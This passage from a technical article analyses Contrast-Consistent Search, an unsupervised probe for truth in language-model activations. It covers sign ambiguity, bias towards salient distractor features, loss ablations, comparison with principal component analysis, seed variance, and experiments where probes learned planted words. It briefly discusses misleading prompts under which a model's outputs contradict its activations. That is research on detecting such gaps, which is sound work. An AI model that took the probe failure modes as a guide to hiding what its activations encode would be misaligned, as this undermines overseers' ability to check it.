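Other prompts can push the output below one half. *Robustness of Contrast-Consistent Search to Adversarial Prompting* gives an example in which UnifiedQA's output fell from 85% to 27% accuracy while CCS fell only from 81% to 80%. On those questions, the probe and the output can both be right at most 27% of the time and both be wrong at most 20% of the time. They therefore agree on at most 47% of the questions, and a user who trusted the output would reverse a good probe and be left with 20% accuracy. Setting the sign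 under an ordinary prompt might avoid this, provided that it stays the same under the misleading one. Agreement with the output is thus least dependable where a probe would be most useful, when the model is saying things that its activations contradict. (Methods that search for labels directly fix the sign differently, through the meanings that the words "True" and "False" already have for the model.)

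### Reversals on one topic

All these repairs set a single sign for the whole dataset. A probe may still be right on most topics and wrong on one, because reversing any subset of its answers leaves the symmetric loss unchanged. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction that encodes truth with one sign for that topic and the opposite sign elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues found such probes in an experiment with a character who answers wrongly about companies.

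Suppose 70% of the questions concern geography and 30% concern medicine, and a probe gets all of the geography right and all of the medicine wrong. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the sign check leaves its answers unflipped, and it looks like an ordinary, imperfect truth probe. If the user tests it only on geography, because those answers are easy to look up, it scores 100%. If instead 30% of the questions concern geography and 70% concern medicine, the same probe gets 30% right and the sign check flips its answers. It then scores 70% again, but gets all of the geography wrong.

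Measuring accuracy by topic would reveal the problem, but that requires known answers in each topic and some idea of where to draw the boundaries between topics. Conjunctions within a single topic could in principle determine that topic's sign without labels, if the model represents them with the same sign as the topic's other statements. In the example, the probe would then call one medical statement false, another true, and their conjunction true, which is a contradiction.

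### What unordered pairs can identify

In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) work out how much a learner can infer from being told only that two examples have opposite labels. The learner has a list of candidate rules, one of which correctly labels every example positive or negative. It receives an endless stream of unordered pairs, each with exactly one positive member, but is not told which member that is. To succeed, it must eventually name the correct rule and never change its answer afterwards. The paper does not discuss CCS, but a contrast pair carries the same kind of information, since one of its two texts is true and the other false, with no indication of which.

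Each example can be drawn as a point, and each observed pair as a line between two points. Li and colleagues prove that the pairs fix the labels within each connected group of points except for one bit, the choice of which side is positive. The contrast pairs of 1,000 separate questions form 1,000 unconnected groups, which leaves 1,000 bits open and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. An extra pair that joins two of these groups removes one bit. For example, exactly one of "Is seven odd? Yes" and "Is seven even? Yes" is true, so pairing them leaves two joint labellings of the questions instead of four. If such links joined all the questions within each of ten topics but none across topics, ten bits would remain, and a global sign check would settle only one of them.

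CCS uses no such links. It connects the answers to different questions only through the shared direction θ, so the probe keeps the same sign across topics only if the direction it finds encodes truth the same way in all of them.

Li and colleagues also prove exactly when the learner can succeed. It must be able to identify the correct rule from positive examples alone. In addition, for any two candidate rules, either one must have all the positive examples of the other, or the two must share at least one positive example and together cover every example. If up to k of the pairs may be wrong, two rules in the second case must share at least 2k + 1 positive examples. Truth and its exact reverse share no positive examples, so no learner can tell them apart using only pairs, however many it sees.

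Guessing which member of each pair is positive, and then learning as if from positive examples, does not solve this problem. Li and colleagues give the example of one rule that makes only a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on positive, and another that makes only b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on positive. A single example known to be positive would distinguish the two rules, but the stream of pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, {a₃, b₃} and so on fits both, so any way of guessing which members are positive will be wrong for at least one of them.

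Stronger assumptions about the candidates can make the orientation recoverable. If the learner knows that exactly one example in the whole domain is negative, every pair must contain it, so the example shared by two different pairs is the negative one. This assumption fails for truth when every statement appears with its negation, because half of the texts are then false. The theorem concerns only the information in the pairs, while a probe also receives activations. These might indicate which end of the direction is "true", but the symmetric CCS loss cannot use that information because it is the same for both ends whatever the activations contain.

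## How the loss and the data favour the most prominent feature

Sign symmetry gives a direction and its opposite the same CCS loss, but otherwise different directions rarely have the same loss. If two features are equally consistent, a probe that reads the stronger one usually reaches a lower loss. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature salient if the data vary a lot along its direction. The preference for salient features comes partly from the loss and partly from how the user prepares the data, so it exists before the probe's random starting weights are chosen.

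### Two consistent features of unequal strength

Suppose an activation consists of only two numbers. After normalisation, the "Yes" text of each pair has the activation x⁺ = (±1, ±2), where the two signs are independent, and the "No" text has x⁻ = −x⁺. The first number is positive if the text is true and negative if it is false. The second encodes a distractor feature, a property that the user does not want the probe to find, such as whether the answer word matches somebody's opinion.

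A probe with weights (1, 0) and b = 0 reads only truth. It gives one text of each pair the probability σ(1) = 0.731 and the other σ(−1) = 0.269. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads only the distractor, and its two outputs are 0.881 and 0.119. Both probes are perfectly consistent. So is every other probe with b = 0, because the two activations are always exact opposites. That leaves the confidence loss to separate them:

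truth: 0.269² = 0.072

distractor: 0.119² = 0.014

The distractor has a fifth of the loss, only because its numbers are twice as large.

This comparison holds the length of the weight vector at 1, but CCS lets the length vary, and a longer vector pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1.

| Length of the weights | Loss of the truth probe | Loss of the distractor probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.014 |
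| 2 | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 |

With unlimited length, both losses approach zero and no longer distinguish the two probes. But a probe along truth always takes twice as much weight as one along the distractor to reach a given loss. Actual training lies between the two cases, since Burns and colleagues start with weights of length 1, let the length change and stop after a set number of steps. The distractor also has an advantage early on, because for weights close to zero the loss is roughly ¼ − |t|/4, where t is the sigmoid's input. Increasing the weights from zero along the distractor therefore lowers the loss twice as fast as increasing them along truth. A run can still end at truth if its random starting weights lie close enough to that direction.

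The top principal component of the differences does not depend on the length of a weight vector or on a starting point. The differences x⁺ − x⁻ are (±2, ±4), with a variance of 4 along truth and 16 along the distractor. The distractor accounts for 80% of the variance, so it is always the top component.

None of this means that the model relies more on the distractor than on truth. Burns and colleagues objected to principal component analysis because variance depends partly on an arbitrary scale, and the same objection applies to CCS at a fixed weight length. If the second number were a quarter as large and the next layer scaled it back up, the distractor probe would have a loss of 0.143 at length 1, and the truth probe would have the lower loss.

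Rescaling the activations before training does not reliably solve the problem. Burns and colleagues divide each group of activations by a single number, which leaves the ratio between the two features at two to one. Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation. That would make the two features equally strong in the example, but only because each has its own coordinate. Features in a language model are usually spread over many coordinates, and then the division does not make them equally strong.

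### What the contrast pairs and the normalisation leave behind

Most of the variation in raw activations is unrelated to truth, and contrast pairs help by cancelling much of it. As an example, an activation might have four orthogonal parts, which encode the answer word, a property of the question, the match between that property and the answer word, and the truth of the text. Suppose half of the questions have the property, half have the right answer "yes", and the two are independent. The table gives made-up strengths for the four parts before and after each step.

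| Part of the activation | Raw | After subtracting the group means | In the difference z⁺ − z⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Property of the question | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Match between the two | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Truth starts as the weakest of four parts, and after both steps it is the weaker of the two that remain. Without the match, it would be the only part left, and a method that merely looked for variance would find it. Laurito and colleagues point out that the original method implicitly assumes that truth is the most salient feature once the answer word is removed.

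CCS does not take the difference before training, so the property of the question is still present with a strength of 5. The consistency loss penalises a probe that reads only this property. Such a probe gives both texts of a pair 0.993, or both 0.007, so its consistency loss is 0.97, while its confidence loss is only 0.00004.

The match survives because it takes opposite values in the two texts, as truth does. Laurito and colleagues derive the same result for a model that has a separate direction for whether exactly one of two features is present. Subtracting the dataset-wide means removes only this direction's average contribution to z⁺ − z⁻, and a probe that reads the remainder has a low CCS loss.

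The same derivation also gives a term that combines the property with truth instead of with the answer word. A probe that reads this term would answer correctly on questions with the property and wrongly on the others. A single sign check cannot correct this kind of reversal on one topic.

A short calculation shows why principal component analysis of the differences has so much in common with CCS. For any direction, let X and Y be the positions of z⁺ and z⁻ along it. Both have a mean of zero after normalisation, so

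Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

where E stands for the average over the dataset. The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two texts of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. In the two-number example the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 for truth and 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 for the distractor. For the property of the question, which is equal in both texts, it is 25 + 25 − 50 = 0. EleutherAI derived the same decomposition and concluded that the principal component method is better motivated than it first appears. But it adds the two qualities together, so a direction with enough variance can win even if it is not consistent.

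### Training with only one of the two losses

Schouten and Bloem removed one part of the CCS loss at a time to measure what each contributes. They used activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which full CCS worked well.

Schouten and Bloem also tested the usual explanation for the confidence loss, that it stops a probe from outputting one half for everything. A probe can do this by shrinking its weights to zero, or by pointing in a direction along which the training activations do not vary. They prevented the first by fixing the weight length at 1 and the second by removing the directions without variation. If the usual explanation were complete, the consistency loss alone, with both safeguards, should have worked about as well as CCS.

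| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only | Consistency loss with both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% | 59% |
| Translations | 99% | 96% | 64% | 74% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% | 64% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% | 58% |

Without the consistency loss, average accuracy fell only from about 96% to 94%. Without the confidence loss it fell to 65%, and the safeguards did not help. Untrained probes averaged a similar 63.9% in tests by Fry and colleagues, though on other models and a different mix of datasets. The consistency loss therefore contributed little by itself. But the choice of datasets probably makes the confidence loss look more effective than it is. Where full CCS works well, truth is likely to be salient already, so a loss term that only rewards variance will find it.

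Schouten and Bloem explain the effect of the confidence loss geometrically. The loss is low when the activations' projections onto the weight vector are far from zero. If the vector's length is fixed, this requires turning it towards directions in which the activations are spread out. On the film reviews, they measured how much of each trained weight vector lay within the first few principal components of the activations. With the confidence loss alone, the cosine similarity between the weights and the first component was above 0.5 on average, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. With the consistency loss alone, the weights lay almost entirely outside the leading components, and full CCS fell in between.

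EleutherAI found a similar pattern with its extension of the principal component method, which also gives separate weights to variance, negation consistency and agreement between paraphrases. The variance term turned out to be important, although the group had expected it to be useless because nothing about truth requires high variance. The negation-consistency term hurt performance when EleutherAI averaged over all layers. The best settings used variance without negation consistency and reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for an equal mix of the two. These differences are small and the test is hard, so they support the ablations only weakly.

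### Consistency relative to the variation

The consistency loss does badly alone because it measures only how far two probabilities are from summing to one, so a direction along which all texts project close to zero will score well. Suppose a pair of texts projects to 0.05 and 0.03 along one direction, and to 3 and −2 along another. The first direction puts both texts on the same side of zero, so it does not separate them into a true and a false one. Yet its probabilities are 0.512 and 0.507, which give a consistency loss of only 0.0004. The second direction does separate the texts, with probabilities of 0.953 and 0.119, but its consistency loss is 0.005, more than ten times as high.

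Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead look for relative contrast consistency, meaning that the two projections of a pair should nearly cancel compared with their own size. One version of this measure is a ratio:

R(θ) = Σ [θ · (z⁺ + z⁻)]² / Σ [(θ · z⁺)² + (θ · z⁻)²]

The sums run over all pairs. R is 0 if the two projections are always exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are always equal. Of the two directions above, the first has a ratio of 1.88 and the second has a ratio of 0.08, so the ratio ranks them correctly.

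On this account, the confidence loss is a crude substitute for the denominator. It steers the probe away from directions with so little variation that any pair looks consistent, but it still favours higher variance among directions that vary enough to avoid this problem. Schouten and Bloem therefore describe it as a bias towards high-variance directions that persists even when the feature of interest is less salient.

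Dividing by the variation would remove that bias, but it would not identify truth. In the two-number example, R is exactly 0 for truth, for the distractor and for every mixture of them, so the preference for the distractor gives way to a tie. Schouten and Bloem also tried subtracting the denominator from the numerator instead of dividing by it. Averaged over pairs, that version gives −2 for truth and −8 for the distractor, and since lower is better, the stronger feature wins again. (Both versions have a closed-form solution, which needs no random starting point.)

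### How closely CCS resembles principal component analysis

If salience explains most of CCS's accuracy, methods without a consistency loss should perform about as well on the same pairs. In the main comparison by Burns and colleagues, CCS averaged 71.2%, the search for a direction with two tight clumps 69.8%, and the top principal component 69.2%. An appendix gives 70.2% and 70.1% for the latter two methods. Farquhar and colleagues cite the fact that these methods reach 97–98% of CCS's accuracy as a sign that the contrast pairs matter more than the consistency loss. That ratio makes the methods look slightly closer than they are, because guessing already gets half of the answers right. Above that 50% baseline, the top component gained 19.2 points compared with CCS's 21.2, or about 91% as much.

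Burns and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion, and titled the relevant part of their paper "Truth is a salient feature". They also found that CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, though results varied widely between datasets. One pair imposes only two conditions on a weight vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, so the consistency requirement can hardly have determined the direction.

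Methods with similar accuracy can still give different answers, so Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers directly. In every case they tested, CCS and the top principal component agreed on more questions than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of the questions, since both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Farquhar and colleagues take the higher agreement as evidence that the consistency condition has little effect. But two methods that read the same activations are likely to fail on the same difficult questions, and so to agree more often than independent methods would, even if they select the direction on different principles.

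Farquhar and colleagues also compared the methods across the layers of Chinchilla. With ordinary prompts, k-means and principal component analysis were overall at least as accurate as CCS.

Fry and colleagues asked instead what CCS is optimising, and found a larger difference from principal component analysis. They started from a property of the sigmoid. If both texts of a pair lie far out on the same side of zero, the outputs hardly differ. Inputs of 6 and 4, for example, give 0.998 and 0.982, whereas inputs of 1 and −1 give 0.731 and 0.269. To be confident and consistent, a probe must therefore separate the two texts while keeping their midpoint near zero. Fry and colleagues wrote this trade-off as a midpoint-displacement loss for weights of length 1:

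L = (λ − 1) D + λ M

D is the average squared separation, [θ · (z⁺ − z⁻)]². M is the average of [θ · (z⁺ + z⁻)]², which is zero if every midpoint lies at zero. The parameter λ sets the balance between D and M. At λ = 0 only D counts, and the method is the same as taking the top principal component of the differences.

The value of λ that best reproduced CCS was always at least 0.9, and usually above 0.95. At those values, the cosine similarity with the CCS weights averaged 0.63, which is high given that CCS weights from different runs averaged only 0.78 with each other. The top principal component averaged 0.17 with the CCS weights. CCS thus puts far more emphasis on keeping the midpoints near zero than principal component analysis does, and it finds a different direction.

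Two very different directions can produce almost the same answers. On Amazon reviews with DeBERTa, the cosine similarity between CCS and the top component averaged only 0.06, but CCS was 94.8% accurate and the top component 94.3%, so both must have been right on the same 89% or more of the questions. This can happen because much of a weight vector can lie in directions along which the differences hardly vary, and that part has little effect on the answers.

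Fry and colleagues also tuned λ to maximise accuracy, which raised the average to 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 73.1% for the top component. This tuning used labels, so the result does not show that an unsupervised method would do as well. They concluded that several losses can achieve high accuracy and that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS.

### Where the two methods part

In some cases one method succeeds and the other fails, which the averages don't show. Schouten and Bloem found three such cases when they moved the probe from the answer word to the full stop after it. At the answer word, the top principal component was between 94% and 100% accurate on all three datasets. At the full stop it fell almost to chance, while CCS stayed above 90%. In Fry and colleagues' results, each method does much better than the other in some cases. In the table, BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no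 questions about short passages, AG News is a set of news topics, and the encoder and decoder are the two halves of UnifiedQA.

| Activations | Dataset | CCS | Top principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, full stop | Cities | 98% | 51% |
| Llama-2-7B, full stop | Comparisons | 92% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B, full stop | Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | Amazon reviews | 94% | 77% |
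| UnifiedQA, encoder | BoolQ | 52% | 78% |
| DeBERTa | AG News | 50% | 83% |

These are among the largest gaps. In 14 of the 20 combinations that Fry and colleagues tested, the two methods were within eight points of each other.

The first three rows are the best evidence that the consistency loss does something that variance alone does not. The information about truth was still present at the full stop, but in a lower-ranked principal component. The second component was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on the Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate on comparisons. Schouten and Bloem think the top component had probably picked up a direction with high overall variance.

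A change to the two-number example shows how CCS could avoid that mistake. Truth stays as it is, but either +3 or −3, chosen at random for each pair, is added to the distractor coordinate of both texts. The coordinate might now be 5 for one text and 1 for the other. The shared amount cancels in the difference, so the distractor still has a variance of 16, compared with 4 for truth, and principal component analysis still selects it. But the distractor coordinate now has the same sign for both texts in every pair, and a distractor probe of length 1 has a CCS loss of 0.52, compared with 0.072 for truth, so CCS selects truth. CCS tends to follow the largest variance among directions that are reasonably consistent, which protects it only from distractors that fail the consistency test.

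The last two rows of the table are harder to explain this way, because there the top component found truth and CCS did not. On AG News, supervised linear probes were 94% to 96% accurate on all four sets of activations that Fry and colleagues used, while CCS was 50% to 59% accurate. The top component also stayed near chance on three of the four sets, but it reached 83% on the fourth, from DeBERTa. A model can therefore represent the right answers clearly enough for a probe trained with labels to read them, but not prominently enough for either unsupervised method to find them.

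## How the random starting point decides the outcome

In the two-number example, the distractor probe has a lower loss than the truth probe, but a CCS run can still end at the truth probe. Each run starts from random weights and reduces the loss step by step, without comparing the two probes. The example is simple enough that we can calculate how often a run ends at the truth probe.

### The ridge between truth and the distractor

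The normalised "Yes" text in that example has the activation (±1, ±2), where the first number encodes truth and the second encodes the distractor. The "No" text has the exact opposite. With weights (θ₁, θ₂) and b held at zero, the input to the sigmoid is ±θ₁ ± 2θ₂, and the larger of the two terms decides its sign. The probe therefore reports truth on every question when |θ₁| is greater than 2|θ₂|, and the distractor on every question when it is smaller. (Either may come out reversed, because of the sign symmetry.)

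Suppose that both weights are positive, since the other cases are mirror images. On half of the questions the two features agree, and the input has size θ₁ + 2θ₂. On the other half they conflict, and the size is |θ₁ − 2θ₂|. Every probe here is perfectly consistent, so only the confidence loss remains:

L = ½ [σ(−(θ₁ + 2θ₂))² + σ(−|θ₁ − 2θ₂|)²]

At the boundary, where θ₁ = 2θ₂, the probe gives both texts of every conflicting pair a probability of one half, which produces the highest possible confidence loss. For weights of length 1, the total loss there is 0.135, compared with 0.072 for the truth probe and 0.014 for the distractor probe. The loss falls on both sides of the boundary, and it falls further on the distractor probe's side.

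Gradient flow is an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It changes each weight at a rate equal to the downward slope of the loss. Let g(r) = 2σ(−r)²σ(r), which is how fast the confidence loss of a pair falls as the size r of its input increases. This function is highest at r = 0, where it equals ¼, and it decreases from there. On the truth side of the ridge, the weights change as follows:

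rate of θ₁ = ½ [g(θ₁ + 2θ₂) + g(θ₁ − 2θ₂)]

rate of θ₂ = g(θ₁ + 2θ₂) − g(θ₁ − 2θ₂)

The first rate is positive. The second is negative, because g is larger for the smaller input. The truth weight grows, the distractor weight shrinks, and the run moves away from the ridge. On the other side the roles are reversed:

rate of θ₁ = ½ [g(2θ₂ + θ₁) − g(2θ₂ − θ₁)]

rate of θ₂ = g(2θ₂ + θ₁) + g(2θ₂ − θ₁)

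Now the truth weight shrinks and the distractor weight grows. In both cases, the probe is least confident about the questions on which the features conflict, so those questions change the weights most, in favour of whichever feature already decides their answers.

A run therefore stays on the side where it started. The truth side consists of all directions within arctan(½), or 26.6 degrees, of either end of the truth axis. If the starting direction is uniformly random, the share of runs that find truth is

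(2/π) · arctan(½) ≈ 0.295

or about 30%. For a distractor k times as strong as truth, the share is (2/π) · arctan(1/k), which gives 50% for equal strengths, 16% for k = 4 and 6% for k = 10. Adding dimensions in which the activations do not vary makes no difference, because the two weights that matter still form a random direction in their own plane.

Since a run never crosses the ridge, training in this example changes none of the probe's answers and only makes it more confident in them. Average accuracy is 64.8% both before and after training, with the runs that find truth scoring 100% and the rest 50%. Real runs depend less on their starting point. Fry and colleagues found that training raised accuracy by about 7 points over random probes, so it does change some answers. One likely reason is that the consistency loss steers a probe away from inconsistent directions, which are common in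 real activations but absent from the example.

### What happens when only the best run counts

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. In the example, this reduces the chance of ending on truth from about 30% with a single run to 0.295¹⁰, or about one in 200,000. At equal weight length, a distractor run has a lower loss than any truth run, so this method keeps a truth run only if all ten runs start on truth's side of the ridge.

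Letting the weights grow does not help. After the same long training time under gradient flow, a distractor run has about a quarter of the loss of a truth run. Selecting the run with the lowest loss amplifies the advantage of whichever feature is already more salient. If truth were twice as strong as the distractor, each run would find truth with a probability of 70%, and the best of ten would almost always be a truth probe.

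The rule is reasonable if some runs get stuck at poor solutions, which is presumably why Burns and colleagues adopted it. In models with both an encoder and a decoder, they also used the loss to decide which half to read the activations from, choosing the one that generally gave the lower loss.

Choosing among seeds is much safer with labels, because the loss used for selection can then measure errors on the task itself, about which the CCS loss contains no information. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers supervised probes for Google's language models, researchers trained every type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest loss on a separate labelled set. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the test loss by only 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median probe type. Choosing a better type of probe lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025.

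The loss of a CCS run on its training pairs also poorly predicts its loss on new pairs. With UnifiedQA and GPT-J, the loss on new pairs sometimes exceeds 0.20, which is what a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. Probes with losses this high have overfitted, and they often classify both texts of a new pair as true, or both as false, with great confidence. Their accuracy can still be high, because the final answer depends on which of the two outputs is larger, and that comparison is right more often than the separate outputs are. This overfitting matters less if the user can add the target questions to the training data, which CCS allows because it needs no labels.

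### How much real runs differ

Comparing all the runs shows how much the seed matters in practice. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7B with 30 seeds for each of nine datasets, and reported the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy at the answer word and at the full stop. In the table, EntailmentBank covers science reasoning, SNLI and RTE involve judging whether one text follows from another, and COPA involves choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event.

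| Dataset | Answer word | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0% | 91 ± 0% |
| Translations | 99 ± 0% | 100 ± 1% |
| Cities | 99 ± 0% | 99 ± 0% |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0% | 93 ± 0% |
| Film reviews | 87 ± 0% | 87 ± 7% |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10% | 82 ± 16% |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14% | 85 ± 6% |
| COPA | 59 ± 6% | 48 ± 2% |
| RTE | 54 ± 6% | 54 ± 7% |

On the simple datasets at the top, the seed makes almost no difference. This fits the basin picture if truth is so much stronger than any other consistent feature that nearly every starting point leads to it. Further down, a user who trains only one probe may get a good or bad one depending on the seed. On SNLI at the answer word, the standard deviation across seeds is 14 points.

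The lowest, median and highest accuracies give a better idea of what lies behind such a spread. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, they were 48%, 93% and 94%. At least half of the runs were therefore within about a point of the best one, while the worst did no better than guessing. On SNLI at the answer word, they were 49%, 86% and 90%. (These figures seem to come from a separate set of runs. On EntailmentBank at the answer word, the lowest accuracy is 84%, which is higher than the mean in the table.)

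A failed run with accuracy near 50% may have learned a distractor unrelated to truth, as in the example, or no clear feature at all, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy alone. The same mechanism can produce two separate groups of runs, and experiments with random words planted in the prompts have produced such two-peaked results.

Schouten and Bloem list accuracies but not the loss of each run, so readers cannot tell whether the lowest-loss rule would have kept a probe with 90% accuracy or one with 49%. The original CCS results don't answer this question either, because the standard deviation of 3.2 points that Burns and colleagues reported is across prompts, after they had discarded nine out of ten runs.

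EleutherAI also describes CCS as highly variable between runs and warns that finding a good probe may take many trials. More trials make it more likely that one of the probes is good, but someone without labels still has to identify it, and the only score CCS provides is the loss.

A probe can be stable under changes of wording without being stable across seeds. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested stability under changes of wording on 16 models. They paired harmful statements with safe ones that contradicted them, and followed each statement with "Yes" and with "No". One of their measures, the contradiction index, is the product of the probe's two "Yes" probabilities plus the product of its two "No" probabilities. It is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

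For models with at least two billion parameters, the index differed by an average of 0.073 between pairs that used direct negation and a mixed set that also included rephrased opposites. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.322. The probes therefore responded to negation, not just to an extra word. Sadiekh and colleagues trained each probe ten times and averaged the results, so the averages don't show whether the ten runs agreed.

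### Many directions, but how many labellings?

One way to count the directions CCS can find is to run it repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones so that no run repeats one. But different directions can give nearly the same answers, so a count of directions may overstate the problem.

Roger (2023) ran this search 20 times with UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 searches, especially with UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions are often good probes too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 gives about a million combinations, so singling out one takes 20 bits of information. By this count, it seems optimistic to hope to list a few truth-like features and pick the right one.

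Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate must both be right on at least 83% of the questions, so their labellings cannot differ very much. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will fit between them. The 20 probes may therefore be different planes that label the texts in nearly the same way. Nobody counted how many distinct labellings the probes produced, which is the number that matters for the choice between truth and a distractor.

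A further test gives limited evidence for a single underlying feature. It subtracts the average activation of the false texts from that of the true texts, then removes the resulting direction from all the activations. Both CCS and supervised probes then fall to about 50% accuracy, so each of the 20 good directions must overlap somewhat with the one removed. But the drop may be due more to linear algebra than to anything specific to language models, because a linear classifier usually has trouble separating two groups of points once they have the same average, even if several independent features distinguished them beforehand.

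On some of the easier datasets, an untrained probe with a random direction is about 75% accurate on average once labels have fixed its sign. Many starting points are therefore already closer to truth, or to its reverse, than chance would suggest, which helps explain why the seed matters so little on these datasets. Training still helps considerably there, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. Different seeds also led to broadly similar directions on the datasets where CCS was accurate, so the large spreads in the table above occur mostly on harder or less clean data.

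### Solving for the direction instead of searching

Schouten and Bloem remove the random start altogether by solving directly for the direction with the best relative contrast consistency. With X = θ · z⁺ and Y = θ · z⁻, the version of their measure that subtracts the variation is

Σ [(X + Y)² − X² − Y²] = 2 Σ XY = θᵀKθ, where K = Σ (z⁺z⁻ᵀ + z⁻z⁺ᵀ)

The matrix K depends only on the activations. The task is to make θᵀKθ as low as possible for weights of length 1. At the lowest point, the slope of θᵀKθ − λ(θᵀθ − 1) must be zero, which gives

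Kθ = λθ

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of K, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by θᵀ gives θᵀKθ = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. Standard software computes it directly. Unless two eigenvalues tie for lowest, the result is the same every time, apart from its sign.

For the version that divides by the variation, the same reasoning leads to Aθ = λBθ, where the matrices A and B are defined by Σ (X + Y)² = θᵀAθ and Σ (X² + Y²) = θᵀBθ. The best direction again has the lowest λ.

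In the two-number example, the subtracted version selects the distractor every time, whereas CCS found truth in 30% of runs. The divided version still ends in a tie.

The subtracted version does better in the modified example, where both texts of a pair share a random +3 or −3 in the distractor coordinate. This shared shift raises the distractor's eigenvalue, averaged over pairs, from −8 to 2 × (9 − 4) = 10, while truth's stays at −2, so the method selects truth. It avoids the mistake of principal component analysis because it keeps only the XY part of the variance of X − Y.

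Results on real activations show the same advantage. All figures in this table are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Top principal component | Subtracted version | Divided version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer word | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
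| SNLI, full stop | 81, 85, 93 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA, answer word | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer word | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

Both eigenvalue methods match CCS almost exactly when it is stable, but when CCS varies between runs, the eigenvalue methods generally score between its worst and best runs, sometimes below the median. On EntailmentBank, a user of either method gives up the chance of a probe with 94% accuracy to avoid the risk of one with 48%. That seems worthwhile when there are no labels to tell the two probes apart.

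Schouten and Bloem had also hoped to distinguish two truth directions: the one that best separates true texts from false ones, and the one in which to move an activation so that the model treats a true text as false. These can differ when truth is correlated with another feature. But using X − Y in place of X + Y only reverses the sign of K, which gives the same eigenvectors in the opposite order, so the method cannot tell the two directions apart.

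A repeatable answer is not necessarily the right one. EleutherAI's extension of the principal component method is also an eigenproblem, and its solution is the eigenvector with the highest eigenvalue. EleutherAI judged the empirical side of that project largely unsuccessful because no variant generalised predictably better than the others.

An eigenproblem returns a whole list of directions, and a later one may be better than the first. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* recommends principal component analysis as a starting point partly because it lets a user examine several components. In Schouten and Bloem's results, for example, the first principal component at the answer word was near chance on both COPA and RTE, while the second was 71% accurate on COPA and 68% on RTE.

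The subtracted version behaves similarly on COPA. The fixed rule selects the first eigenvector, which seems to track whether an event is pleasant or unpleasant. The second eigenvector is 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. Schouten and Bloem needed labels to measure that accuracy, but the sizes of the eigenvalues can show a user that there is more than one candidate.

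## Experiments in which probes learned something other than the truth

A failed probe may have learned a distractor or nothing at all, and accuracy alone is not enough to determine which. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments that can distinguish these cases. In two of them, they added a second yes-or-no property to the prompts, unrelated to the right answers, and recorded its value for every question. They could then score each probe against both the right answers and the added property.

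The researchers used three models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, which was also used in the original CCS experiments; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. Most of the questions came from IMDb film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia, where the model has to choose the right topic for a short text from two options. For each prompt, they trained CCS, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means with 50 seeds each, and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

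### "Banana" and "Shed"

The ordinary prompt is a film review followed by a label, which is positive in one text of the pair and negative in the other. For the modified prompt, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

With the ordinary prompt, all three methods predicted the sentiment of the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. With the extra word, accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, and PCA and k-means predicted the word instead. CCS accuracy on the word had two peaks across runs that differed only in their random starting weights. A substantial number of runs predicted the word with 100% accuracy. The others did not, and they mostly did not predict the sentiment either, since CCS was also near chance on it. In a plot of the top three principal components, the activations still formed groups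 by sentiment, but less clearly than by word.

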